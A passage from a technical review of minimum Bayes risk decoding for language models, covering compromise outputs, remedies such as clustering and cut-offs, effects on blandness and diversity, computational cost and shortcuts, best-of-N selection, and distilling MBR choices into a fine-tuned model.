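The mixture, C, loses once one kind has a clear majority. With six samples of A, two of B and two of C, A scores 0.74 and C stays at 0.68. C also loses if the program ignores weak similarities. If similarities below 0.7 count as zero, then with the original sample counts A and B score 0.4 each and C scores 0.2.

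*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) illustrates the problem with numbers on a line. Suppose the samples form two clusters, a larger one around 0 and a smaller one around 10. If the utility is minus the squared distance, the best output is the mean, which lies between the clusters, where there are hardly any samples. MBR decoding must return a sample, so it picks one on the inner edge of a cluster. If the utility instead drops quickly to zero with distance, the best output is near the center of the larger cluster.

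In their text example, a prompt tells a customer service model to answer a complaint about a faulty router with either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of the six candidates, two are lists, three are emails and one combines a short list with a line to send to the store. MBR decoding with BLEURT picks the combined answer, which breaks the instruction.

Mixtures are sometimes useful. Eikema and colleagues point out that "the answer could be either A or B" may be a reasonable reply when the model is unsure. In the summaries that Tomov and colleagues constructed, combining facts from several samples was an advantage because the facts were compatible, but two formats in one reply are often incompatible.

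For ambiguous requests, *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) proposes scoring an output against the possible choices behind the request, such as its different meanings, instead of against other outputs. The best output y maximizes:

Σ P(ω | x) × u(y, ω), summed over all choices ω

Suppose a question has two equally likely meanings. An answer to only one of them is worth 1 if that meaning was intended and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.5. An answer that covers both and is worth 0.6 either way is better. If one meaning has a probability of 0.7, answering only that one is better, because its expected utility is 0.7. The rule can still favor a compromise, but only if the compromise is useful under the possible meanings, not merely because it resembles other samples.

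### How often is the chosen text the best of its kind?

To measure the problem, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of samples in which they controlled the kinds of response. A third of the sets varied in dialogue act (informing, asking, directing or committing to something), a third in emotion and a third in format (a sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table). OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, wrote 25 responses of each kind for every prompt, 350,000 in total.

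The researchers ran MBR decoding on each whole set and noted which kind of response it chose. They then ran it again using only the responses of that kind. If both runs picked the same text, the choice was the best of its kind according to the utility. The table shows how often this happened.

| Utility | Dialogue act | Emotion | Format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 37% | 33% | 39% | 36% |
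| BLEURT | 41% | 51% | 53% | 48% |

A random choice would pass this test 4% of the time, since there are 25 responses of each kind. MBR decoding does far better but still fails more than half the time. The two runs' full rankings of responses of one kind were almost independent, with average rank correlations of 0.08 for BERTScore and 0.14 for BLEURT.

When MBR decoding fails, the text it chooses isn't necessarily a mixture. Suppose half the samples are questions and half are offers. One question has an average similarity of 0.80 to the questions and 0.20 to the offers, so it scores 0.50. Another has averages of 0.75 and 0.35, so it scores 0.55. MBR decoding picks the second, perhaps because it sounds a little like an offer, but it may still be a good question.

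The experiment therefore shows that other kinds of answer influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much worse the chosen text is, because nobody rated the quality of the responses. The sets are also artificial, because a real model would rarely split its answers evenly between four formats or six emotions. For most prompts, one kind of answer would probably dominate, and a compromise would be less likely to be chosen.

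### Three ways to discount other kinds of answer

The simplest remedy is the cut-off from the example above, which sets any utility below a threshold to zero. Eikema and colleagues tuned the threshold on part of their data and chose 0.918 for BERTScore and 0.512 for BLEURT. BERTScore presumably needs the higher threshold because it gives fairly high scores even to quite different texts.

The clustering method sorts the samples into groups, then runs MBR decoding within the largest one. The researchers fine-tuned an embedding model on labeled responses so that texts with the same dialogue act, emotion or format would get similar vectors. The program tries dividing the samples into two to six groups. If no division is clear enough, it treats them all as one group, which gives ordinary MBR decoding.

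The third remedy, structure embeddings, uses the same vectors without fixed groups. It multiplies the utility of two texts by the similarity of their vectors:

u′(y, y′) = u(y, y′) × cos(φ(y), φ(y′))

Here φ(y) is the vector of text y and cos is cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If two texts have a utility of 0.8 and a structural similarity of 0.5, the comparison counts for 0.4. The method worked considerably better when structural similarities below a threshold counted as zero.

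On held-out prompts, the cut-off raised the share of choices that were the best of their kind by 12 points with BERTScore and 6 with BLEURT. Clustering raised it by 37 and 28 points, and structure embeddings by 39 and 29. Clustering and structure embeddings had an advantage because their embedding model had learned from labels for the same differences that the test measured. The cut-off uses no labels once its threshold is set.

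### Did the answers get better?

Eikema and colleagues then tested the remedies on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which have no labels for the kinds of answer. They drew 30 samples per prompt from OLMo 2 and used BERTScore as the utility. Prometheus judged each answer against one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval and against one from GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The table shows how often Prometheus chose the OLMo 2 answer.

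| Benchmark | Ordinary MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, first turn only | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, both turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

Clustering was the only remedy that beat ordinary MBR decoding in all three settings, by 0.5 to 3.7 points. The differences on AlpacaEval were tiny, and the scores were so high that there was little room to improve.

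The largest gain, 13.7 points for the cut-off on the first turn of MT-Bench, amounts to 11 of 80 prompts. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if this were the only comparison, but it is the best of nine. The gain also fits poorly with the cut-off's result on both turns, which averages the win rates for the two turns. If the first-turn results were about the same in both tests, the cut-off must have done about 16 points worse than ordinary MBR decoding on the second turn. Eikema and colleagues suggest that answers vary less later in a conversation, which would explain a smaller gain but not a loss.

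The judge is another reason for caution. Prometheus preferred the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model to GPT-4o on 76% of prompts even when OLMo used ordinary MBR decoding, which suggests that it favors some feature of OLMo's answers other than quality. The researchers warn that such judges can favor long or elaborate responses. They also didn't include greedy decoding in the comparison, so the results don't show whether ordinary MBR decoding had already made the answers worse.

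If compromise outputs were the main problem, the remedies should help most on prompts whose samples differ most in structure. Eikema and colleagues checked this by grouping prompts by the spread of their samples' structural vectors, and found no clear trend. The result of this test, the most direct one on realistic prompts, doesn't support their explanation, although 80 MT-Bench prompts may be too few to reveal a trend.

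The cut-off might instead have helped by reducing the influence of poor samples. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, had seen a similar effect in a system that reused existing captions. For a new photograph, it found the most similar photographs in a collection, pooled their captions and returned the one with the highest average similarity to the others. The results were better when each caption's score counted only the captions most similar to it, for example 125 out of 450. Captions of unrelated scenes then had no influence, whether or not the good captions fell into several groups.

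### Vague wording is safer

Consensus can also favor vague wording when there is only one kind of answer. Devlin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and reward. "A red car" is a better caption than "a car" if the car is red, but a much worse one if it is blue.

Suppose a caption scores 1 if it gives a car's correct color, 0.7 if it gives no color and 0.2 if it gives the wrong one. If the system assigns a 60% probability to the car being red, "a red car" has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so "a car" is the better choice. If that probability is above 62.5%, the caption should mention the color. A consensus text is therefore likely to be vaguest where the samples disagree most, which is also where a specific statement is most likely to be wrong. *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015) gives this as a reason to choose the consensus caption, because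 it helps keep out false details.

The utility affects how strong this tendency is. Devlin and colleagues compared BLEU with CIDEr, an overlap score that gives more weight to rare phrases. For one photograph, the caption selected using BLEU was "A bedroom with a bed and a couch", and the one selected using CIDEr was "A hotel room with two beds and a table". The researchers' own impression was that the CIDEr captions tended to be more descriptive.

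Human judges did not favor the more descriptive captions. They rated 26.5% of the CIDEr captions as at least as good as a human-written caption, compared with 27.6% of the BLEU captions. A system that wrote new captions reached 34.0%, although its BLEU score was about the same. That gap can't be attributed to blandness, because a borrowed caption was written for a different photograph and may be wrong.

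### The most probable text can be blander

MBR decoding usually replaces greedy decoding or beam search, which can also produce bland text. In conversation, the most probable reply may be "I don't know", even if longer, more informative replies together have most of the probability. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (Borgeaud and Emerson, 2019) cites this "boring output problem" as a reason to choose a representative text rather than the most probable one.

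They generated up to 100 captions per photograph with beam search and let the captions vote for one another, weighting each vote by the caption's probability. Votes based on BLEU amount to ordinary MBR decoding. BLEU penalizes information that is missing from the reference, so the researchers also tried measures that don't. One of them is the share of the voter's words that appear in the candidate:

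overlap(v, c) = (number of different words that v and c share) / (number of different words in v)

If the voter is "a dog" and the candidate is "a brown dog on grass", the overlap is 2/2 = 1, so the extra detail doesn't lower the score. A measure that, like BLEU, uses the share of the candidate's words that appear in the voter would give 2/5 = 0.4.

The table shows how many different captions and different pairs of neighboring words each method produced across the whole MSCOCO set of photographs, with a beam of 100.

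| Method | Different captions | Different word pairs | Average length | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4,150 | 2,479 | 9.1 words | 26.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | 6,763 | 2,446 | 9.3 words | 28.7 |
| Voting with word overlap | 10,808 | 3,596 | 11.2 words | 24.6 |

MBR decoding with BLEU produced 63% more distinct captions than beam search but slightly fewer distinct word pairs, so more photographs got their own caption, though the phrases were much the same. Voting with word overlap increased both counts, and its captions were a little longer than the human ones, which averaged 10.6 words. It had the lowest BLEU score of the three methods, but BLEU penalizes extra information, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse captions.

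Borgeaud and Emerson also had people compare captions for 500 photographs. The voted captions were chosen using a measure based on shared word pairs, which had produced 9,248 different captions. People rated the voted caption better than the ordinary beam search caption in 106 cases and worse in 73, a statistically significant difference. But they rated the voted caption much better in only 27 cases, and the beam search caption much better in 40.

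That second difference is not significant, but it is consistent with the trade-off between risk and reward. More detail usually makes a caption better, but makes it much worse if the model has misread the photograph. In English-to-German translation, people preferred the voted version in 69 cases and beam search with a length correction in 44.

Borgeaud and Emerson used small models and drew their candidates from beam search, so the size of these effects may differ in current systems. Their results still show that choosing the consensus need not reduce variety compared with beam search, and Müller and Sennrich found the same for rare words in translation. Borgeaud and Emerson's results also show that the choice of utility strongly affects the result.

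### Variety in the answers of chat models

Wu and colleagues compared the style of greedy answers with that of answers chosen by best-of-N or MBR decoding with Prometheus. The answers came from two Llama-3 models responding to the AlpacaEval prompts. They measured the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and the Flesch-Kincaid score, which estimates a text's difficulty from the length of its words and sentences.

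| Method | Type-token ratio | Flesch-Kincaid | Answers without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.514 | 12.13 | 30.2% |
| Best-of-N | 0.520 | 12.40 | 30.8% |
| MBR decoding | 0.521 | 12.24 | 27.8% |

The differences between MBR and greedy answers were very small. MBR answers had a slightly more varied vocabulary, even though they were somewhat longer on average and longer texts tend to repeat more words. The only hint of greater uniformity was that MBR answers used slightly more bulleted or numbered lists.

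These figures are weak evidence about whether the answers sound alike. The type-token ratio measures variety within each text, so a hundred stories with the same plot and opening line could all have a high ratio. It also doesn't measure whether the ideas are original. The result may depend on the judge, since Prometheus was told to reward creativity, which a utility such as BERTScore does not measure.

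The gains in creative writing don't rule out blandness either. GPT-4o compared the answers one prompt at a time, so it couldn't detect whether different users were getting nearly the same story.

MBR decoding must give less variety than random sampling when many people make the same request. Suppose a model writes a detective story 60% of the time and a romance 40% of the time. If MBR decoding draws a large sample for each request and always picks a story of the more common kind, almost everyone gets a detective story. Greedy decoding gives even less variety, because everyone gets the same story. So whether MBR decoding makes a service more uniform depends on which method it replaces.

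*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) argues more broadly that shared preferences can narrow the range of works that survive selection, even when the system that generates them can produce novel ones. This applies to MBR decoding if many people rely on the same model and utility, but the argument is not based on measurements of MBR outputs. Training a model on consensus choices could reduce variety further, because it changes the samples themselves.

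### Asking for several different answers

An application can also show the user several outputs. Returning the candidates with the highest consensus scores works poorly because they tend to be nearly identical. In the example with A, B and C, the top two would both be Cs. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* offers two alternatives.

The first, Diverse MBR, subtracts a penalty for similarity between the outputs. It looks for the set H of k outputs that maximizes:

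Σ (consensus score of h) − (λ/k) × Σ u(h, h′)

The first sum covers every output h in the set. The second sum covers every ordered pair of different outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two outputs and λ = 0.5, a pair of Cs scores 1.36 − 0.50 = 0.86, while an A and a B score 1.12 − 0.05 = 1.07.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program adds one output at a time. The first is always the ordinary MBR output, because there are no earlier outputs for it to resemble. In the example, the program would start with C and then add an A or a B, for a total of 0.94. So diverse MBR, as the researchers ran it, keeps the compromise output and adds alternatives to it.

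The second method, k-medoids MBR, matches each pseudo-reference with the most similar output in the chosen set and maximizes the total of these similarities. An A and a B together score 4 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 9.2. An A and a C score 8.4, and two Cs score 6.8. The best pair is one A and one B, so the compromise, C, is not chosen. The program again uses an approximate search, so it may not find the best set.

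The researchers tested both methods on translation, image captioning, question writing, building short sentences from given words, and news summarization. They used BERTScore as the utility and asked for 4 to 12 outputs. They measured variety by counting distinct word pairs and by computing the BLEU score of each output against the others.

On translation and captions, Diverse MBR gave more varied outputs at the same average quality than diverse beam search, which penalizes overlap between groups of beams. On question writing and the short sentences, Diverse MBR's outputs contained more distinct word pairs but also had slightly higher BLEU scores against one another, which indicates more overlap. The researchers suspect that diverse beam search looks more varied on BLEU because its outputs differ more in length.

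Variety also improved the best output in the set. In German-to-English translation, the best output from either method was closer to the human translation than the best from ordinary MBR, and k-medoids MBR did best on this measure of all the methods tested. A user who can choose from a few different versions is therefore more likely to find a good match. However, all these measurements are automatic, and none of the tasks was as open-ended as writing a story.

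### What have people judged?

The human evaluations of MBR decoding were not designed to detect blandness. Freitag and colleagues had translators mark errors and rate quality, and Wu and colleagues had volunteers choose the answer they preferred. A volunteer may have preferred one answer because the other was predictable and boring, but may equally have chosen it for its accuracy, detail or length. The claim that readers find consensus text bland is still an inference from how the method works.

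People may even rate bland texts higher when they judge each text on its own. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated a language model's continuations of a sentence, generated with various sampling settings. Their ratings fell as the settings allowed more diversity, and were lowest by far for unadjusted samples. Many of those samples were barely coherent, so the ratings don't show that people dislike originality. The raters also agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.2, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement.

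A better test would have people rate many outputs from each method for how specific, surprising and repetitive they are, separately from whether they are correct. It would also need to include random samples and greedy outputs, since a text can only be judged bland against what else the model could have written.

### When a typical answer is what the user wants

For many tasks, an unusual answer is more likely to be a mistake than an improvement. A routine contract summary, for example, should contain what most careful readers would put in it. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) applies MBR selection to business tasks to keep invented details out of the output.

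*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that MBR decoding reduced hallucinations and made empty outputs less likely in live speech translation. The developers still left it out of their final system. With 32 samples and chrF as the utility, their Qwen models did about as well as with greedy decoding but needed much more computation.

Even in creative work, some people want to see the typical answer first. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) studied a writing tool that shows users what an AI model would most commonly produce and can steer its suggestions away from that. Of the 16 participants, 10 said the study had changed how they thought about AI-generated text. Three were skeptical of automatic steering, including one who wanted to see the most frequent ideas first and then make the writing more creative by hand. Another worried that if everyone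 used such a tool to avoid the consensus, the alternatives would become common too.

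## What does it cost to run, and how far can the cost be cut?

MBR decoding generates N candidates and makes about N² comparisons for each input, and the utility determines which step takes longer. Generating the candidates takes nearly all the time with COMET and recent translation models, but the comparisons take most of it when a language model is the judge. Researchers have found ways to skip most of the comparisons with little loss of quality, but this saves much time only when the comparisons are the slow step.

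### Generations and comparisons

If one generation takes g seconds and one comparison takes c seconds, choosing an output from N samples takes about gN + cN² seconds. Going from 32 samples to 256 multiplies the generations by 8 and the comparisons by 64, from 1,024 to 65,536. Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms*, point out that these comparisons are for a single sentence. A text of 1,000 sentences would need 65.5 million. If the utility gives the same score in both directions, about half as many comparisons are enough.

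The two parts take equally long when N = g/c. With fewer samples, generation takes longer, and with more samples, comparison does.

*Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021) compared samples using BEER, a metric that doesn't involve a neural network. With 100 samples, sampling took about 60% of the running time. If the comparisons took the other 40%, sampling and comparison would take equal time at about 150 samples.

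Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) timed MBR decoding with COMET on three translation models of 8 to 30 billion parameters in *Quit While You're Ahead*. With 512 samples per segment, generation took 53.5 seconds on two RTX A6000 graphics cards and selection took 1.4 seconds. At these rates, selection would take as long as generation only at about 20,000 samples. Newer chips would speed up both steps, so the ratio matters more than the exact times.

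How much computation a learned metric needs depends on its design as well as its size. COMET can make 262,144 comparisons in only 1.4 seconds because it turns each text into a vector separately. Its large network processes each of the 512 samples only once, and a much smaller network then compares the vectors. BLEURT reads the two texts together, so it has to run the whole network for every pair. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, used BLEURT with 256 candidates and say this takes too much computation for everyday use.

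A language model judge also reads both texts together, and it usually writes an explanation before giving a score. If an answer has 300 tokens and an explanation has 100, then with 30 samples the model writes 9,000 tokens of answers and the judge writes 90,000 tokens of explanations. If both models write at the same speed, judging takes longer than generating with more than three samples. A judge that gave only a score would avoid most of this computation, but it might grade less accurately.

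Wu and colleagues timed generation and judging with seven-billion-parameter models, 12 candidates and two A100 chips. Judging took much longer, even though the judge handled 32 comparisons at a time. The benefit leveled off at about 20 candidates in their tests, so a developer could use 20 instead of 30. That would cut the comparisons from 900 to 400 with little loss of quality.

Another experiment used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. With the larger Llama-3 model as both generator and judge, this reduced the average time per generation from 59.3 to 52.9 seconds without lowering the quality scores. Speculative decoding makes each step faster but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

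### Using fewer pseudo-references

The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare N candidates with only S pseudo-references, which takes N × S comparisons. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good translation, while a larger S makes the consensus scores more accurate. Accuracy improves more slowly as S grows, so S can stay well below N.

Eikema and Aziz tested this on translation between English and each of German, Romanian and Nepali. When they used the same samples as both candidates and pseudo-references, quality rose steadily as they went from 30 samples to 405, and 405 samples required 164,025 comparisons. With 1,005 candidates and 100 pseudo-references, they needed 100,500 comparisons and got higher BEER scores on all three language pairs. Very small values of S made the translations noticeably worse and the results less stable.

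However, fewer comparisons don't always mean less time. If their timings for 100 samples scale up as the formula above implies, the version with 1,005 candidates takes about 12% longer than the one with 405, because the extra generations add more time than the fewer comparisons save.

### A cheap utility first

The same paper proposes coarse-to-fine MBR decoding, which uses a cheap utility to narrow down the candidates:

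1. Generate N candidates.
2. Score each of them against S pseudo-references with a cheap utility.
3. Keep the T candidates with the highest scores.
4. Score these against L pseudo-references with the expensive utility and return the best.

This takes N × S fast comparisons and T × L slow ones. With N = 1,000 candidates, S = 100, T = 50 and L = 200, that is 100,000 fast comparisons and 10,000 slow ones, instead of a million slow ones.

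The first round could also use the slower utility with very few pseudo-references, but the scores would be noisy. Eikema and Aziz ranked 300 candidates by their average BEER score over 1,000 samples, then tried to reproduce the ranking with less computation. BEER scores from five samples varied widely between attempts, while scores from a simple measure of shared word pairs with 100 samples were more stable and followed the ranking fairly well.

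The faster utility can discard candidates that the slower one would have scored highest. With the earlier German idiom, for example, a first round based on word overlap might remove the correct translations before a learned metric scored them. Keeping more candidates reduces this risk but saves less computation.

### Dropping candidates that are unlikely to win

Most candidates fall behind after a few comparisons, so *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning* (Cheng and Vlachos, 2023) describes a way to stop scoring them early. In the version that Chen and colleagues ran, the program first compares every candidate with 8 pseudo-references. It then redraws those pseudo-references at random 500 times, allowing repeats, to estimate how much the ranking depends on chance. If a candidate catches up with the leader in only 3 of the 500 redraws, the program estimates its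 chance of catching up at 0.6% and drops it. The program compares the remaining candidates with 16 pseudo-references, then 32, and so on up to 512.

In translation tests on three language pairs, Cheng and Vlachos matched the accuracy of full MBR decoding with at least 7 times fewer utility calls for chrF++ and 15 times fewer for COMET. The saving should be largest when one candidate is clearly ahead, because the program has to keep comparing candidates that are nearly tied. In a near tie, however, it matters less which candidate the program returns.

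Successive halving drops candidates on a fixed schedule instead of using a confidence threshold. In each round, it drops the worse half and compares the rest with twice as many pseudo-references. Jinnai and Ariu apply this approach to MBR decoding in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024).

The four translations from the first section show how halving works. Counting a text's similarity to itself as 1, full MBR decoding takes 16 comparisons and returns a. Suppose the program happens to draw c as the first pseudo-reference, and then a and b:

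| Round | Pseudo-references | Average scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a 0.7, b 0.5, c 1.0, d 0.2 | a, c |
| 2 | a, b | a 0.9, c 0.6 | a |

The program finds the right answer with 8 comparisons. If it had drawn the outlier d first, the scores would have been 0.2 for a, 0.3 for b, 0.2 for c and 1.0 for d. Candidate a would have dropped out in the first round, and b would have won the second. The loss would have been small here, because b's consensus score over the other three texts is 0.53 and a's is 0.57.

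With 256 candidates and one pseudo-reference in the first round, halving takes eight rounds of 256 comparisons each, or 2,048 in total instead of 65,536. A single pseudo-reference is a poor basis for dropping half the candidates, so a larger budget that allows several in the first round would be safer.

### Filling in missing scores

Trabelsi and colleagues compute only some of the scores and estimate the rest. The scores form a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, and the rows tend to follow similar patterns. If candidate a scores 0.8 and 0.6 against two pseudo-references, and candidate b scores 0.4 against the first, a simple guess for b's score against the second is 0.3, half of a's.

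Matrix completion does this with several patterns at once. It approximates each score as:

u(yᵢ, yⱼ) ≈ aᵢ₁bⱼ₁ + aᵢ₂bⱼ₂ + … + aᵢᵣbⱼᵣ

The a values describe the candidates, the b values describe the pseudo-references, and r is the number of patterns. The program fits the a values to the known scores while holding the b values fixed, then fits the b values while holding the a values fixed, and repeats until the values barely change. It can then average each completed row as usual.

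Chen and colleagues tested this with ten patterns and one-eighth of the comparisons, or 32,768 of the 262,144 for a sentence with 512 candidates. For Qwen3 on one test set, the COMET score of the chosen translations fell only from 0.8357 to 0.8352. Nearly all the other automatic scores were also statistically equivalent to those of full MBR decoding. The method should work less well when an unusual pair has a score that can't be predicted from the other scores.

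### Averaging the pseudo-references

If a utility turns each text into a vector before comparing them, one can average the vectors of all the pseudo-references and compare each candidate with that average. This method, which Vamvas and Sennrich propose in *Linear-Time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024), reduces N² comparisons to N. It is exact for cosine similarity between vectors of length 1, as the earlier formula for the centroid implies, but approximate for COMET, because the network that compares the vectors is not linear.

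The approximation can go wrong when the samples fall into distinct groups, like the earlier clusters around 0 and 10 on a line. The average pseudo-reference lies between the groups, so the approximation would favor a compromise output there, even if the utility drops quickly with distance.

Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues use several averages instead of one in *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). They group the pseudo-references into k clusters and compare each of the N candidates with each cluster's center, which takes N × k comparisons plus the clustering itself. With 256 candidates and 16 clusters, that is 4,096 comparisons. In the example above, two clusters with centers at 0 and 10 would solve the problem.

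Neither form of averaging works with a language model judge or with BLEURT, because these process both texts together and have no separate vector for each text to average. Averaging is therefore available mainly for utilities whose comparisons already take little compute. Using fewer pseudo-references, dropping weak candidates and filling in missing scores require only the scores, so these methods could also be used with a judge. However, the speed-ups reported here come from translation metrics, and a judge's coarse grades from 1 to 5 might make early decisions less reliable.

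Some structured answers, such as the lists of relations described earlier, don't require pairwise comparisons. Tomov and colleagues point out that for many structures, the time to compute the best consensus answer grows only in proportion to the number of samples.

### Generating fewer candidates

All these shortcuts still require generating N samples. If selection takes a share s of the total time, removing it entirely speeds up the process by a factor of only 1/(1 − s). In the COMET timings above, s is about 2.5%, so even instant selection would save less than two seconds out of 55.

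Chen and colleagues therefore propose QUIT, which stops generating once the best consensus score has settled:

1. Generate eight candidates and run MBR decoding on all the candidates so far.
2. Record the highest consensus score.
3. Repeat until there are eight recorded scores, which takes 64 candidates.
4. If the highest and lowest of the eight differ by at most 0.001, return the current winner.
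5. Otherwise, start a new set of eight scores and continue, up to 512 candidates.

The window is the number of scores in a set, which is eight here. The table shows average times per segment for all three models on two test sets, covering 19 language pairs.

| Method | Generation | Selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MBR decoding | 53.52 s | 1.40 s | 54.92 s |
| Dropping unlikely candidates | 53.52 s | 0.33 s | 53.85 s |
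| Filling in missing scores | 53.52 s | 0.53 s | 54.05 s |
| QUIT, window of 4 | 12.95 s | 0.14 s | 13.08 s |
| QUIT, window of 8 | 24.69 s | 0.43 s | 25.13 s |
| QUIT, window of 16 | 39.58 s | 0.88 s | 40.46 s |

With a window of eight, QUIT generated an average of 252 candidates instead of 512 and ran 1.47 to 2.66 times as fast as full MBR decoding, depending on the model and test set. Most automatic scores were statistically equivalent to those with all 512 candidates. A window of four saved more time but lowered quality slightly, especially for Qwen3.

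The results depend heavily on the threshold, which is 0.001 by default. With a threshold ten times stricter, QUIT used all 512 candidates for 83% of the sentences, and the speed-up fell to 1.06. With a threshold ten times looser, it used 95 candidates on average, but the scores were significantly worse than with the default in 21 of 30 comparisons. Even when the consensus score is stable, a later sample could still be better than the best candidate so far.

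It isn't clear how much of the saving comes from deciding separately for each sentence when to stop generating candidates. The other methods in the comparison all generated 512 candidates, so a system that generated a fixed 252 for every sentence might have done about as well. The gains from a large sample were small. In the fastest setting with a window of four, QUIT used 45 candidates on average and scored 0.668 on xCOMET, a learned metric. With about 500 candidates, it scored 0.677 and took 12 times as long.

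Better candidates can also reduce the number needed. Eikema and Aziz found that beam search and nucleus sampling can supply small sets of promising candidates, from which MBR decoding then removes the odd ones. They still recommend unadjusted sampling for the pseudo-references, to avoid biased estimates. Drawing the two sets separately takes N + S generations, so it saves time only if both sets are small.

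A developer can also pay for MBR decoding once, during training, by teaching a model to produce the consensus output directly.

### Replacing or filtering with a reference-free scorer

Best-of-N scores each candidate once, so 256 candidates take 256 calls instead of the 65,536 needed for MBR decoding. Finkelstein and colleagues compared the two methods on English-to-German translation with a model of 375 million parameters. On an older version of COMET, scaled to roughly 0 to 100, beam search scored 57.79, best-of-N with a version of MetricX scored 59.21 and MBR decoding with BLEURT scored 59.35. Professional translators gave best-of-N 1.289 error points per segment and beam search 1.422. The translators did not rate the output of MBR decoding itself.

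Best-of-N did much better here than in the 2021 evaluation by Freitag and colleagues, where it did worse than beam search. The scorer here was newer, and epsilon sampling produced better candidates. With a good scorer, best-of-N may give most of the benefit of MBR decoding while making far fewer calls.

More candidates can make best-of-N worse, however. Chen and colleagues used CometKiwi, a reference-free scorer, to select translations from Hy-MT2, the largest of their three models. They evaluated the selected translations with GEMBA, which uses a language model to mark errors and gives better translations scores closer to zero. On the 2024 test set, best-of-N scored −2.37 with all 512 candidates and −2.03 when QUIT stopped it early with a window of four. MBR decoding scored −1.79 with all candidates and −1.78 when stopped early. This pattern fits metric bias. The effect was smaller on the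 2025 test set and did not appear for every model.

Another option is to filter the candidates with a reference-free scorer and then choose among the rest by consensus. Keeping 32 of 256 candidates and comparing them with one another takes 256 scores and 1,024 comparisons. With a language model judge, one might keep only 12 candidates and make 144 comparisons. If most of the remaining candidates are sound, the comparisons can rule out a strange one that the scorer overrated.

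If only the 32 survivors serve as pseudo-references, they reflect the scorer's ratings as well as the model's distribution, and they may share faults that the scorer fails to detect. Comparing the survivors with 64 random samples from the original 256 would avoid this problem and take 2,048 comparisons. But those samples would include some of the poor ones that the filter removed, so the better choice depends on whether the scorer or the model makes more errors.

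## Can a model be fine-tuned to give the consensus output directly?

Fine-tuning can achieve this to a large extent. Several models trained on the choices of MBR decoding came close to its quality with a single generation, and some did better. Training a model to imitate the selected outputs works well when they come from a stronger model, but helps much less when they come from the model itself. In that case, training that also uses the low-scoring candidates has worked better. Most of this evidence comes from automatic metrics and language model judges.

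### Two recipes

Both recipes for MBR distillation start with a model called the teacher, which generates many candidates for each of a large number of inputs. A program computes the candidates' consensus scores, and the developer trains a second model, the student, on the results. The inputs need no human-written answers. The student can be a copy of the teacher, in which case the process is self-training.

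In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to imitate the candidate ŷ with the highest consensus score. Training reduces −log P(ŷ | x), which makes ŷ more probable. In the earlier idiom example, a correct translation beat the more common literal one. After training on many such choices, the student may give correct wordings the highest probability, so that beam search or greedy decoding finds them. It can't compare samples when it translates a new sentence, so it has to learn general patterns from these choices.

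Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, and a setting called β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. For MBR distillation, the preferred output y⁺ is usually the candidate with the highest consensus score and the rejected output y⁻ the one with the lowest. Training reduces:

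−log σ(β × [log(P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here P₀ is the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the bracketed term is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the bracketed term becomes log 4, and with β = 0.7 the loss falls to about 0.32.

The bracket is also log 4 if the probability of y⁺ halves and that of y⁻ falls to an eighth. The probability that the two outputs lose then goes to texts that the program never scored. This is a known danger of the formula, and it is why β matters.

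### Imitating the selected translation

Finkelstein and colleagues tested the supervised recipe on the English-to-German model from their comparison of MBR decoding and best-of-N, again with BLEURT as the utility. The table shows scores on the 2020 version of COMET. All the fine-tuned models used beam search.

| Training data | Sentences | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, beam search | – | 57.79 |
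| No fine-tuning, MBR decoding | – | 59.35 |
| The model's own beam search outputs | 30,426 | 57.08 |
| The model's own MBR outputs | 30,426 | 58.02 |
| The model's own MBR outputs | 200,000 | 59.94 |
| Human translations | 30,426 | 60.95 |
| MBR outputs from PaLM-2 | 200,000 | 63.51 |

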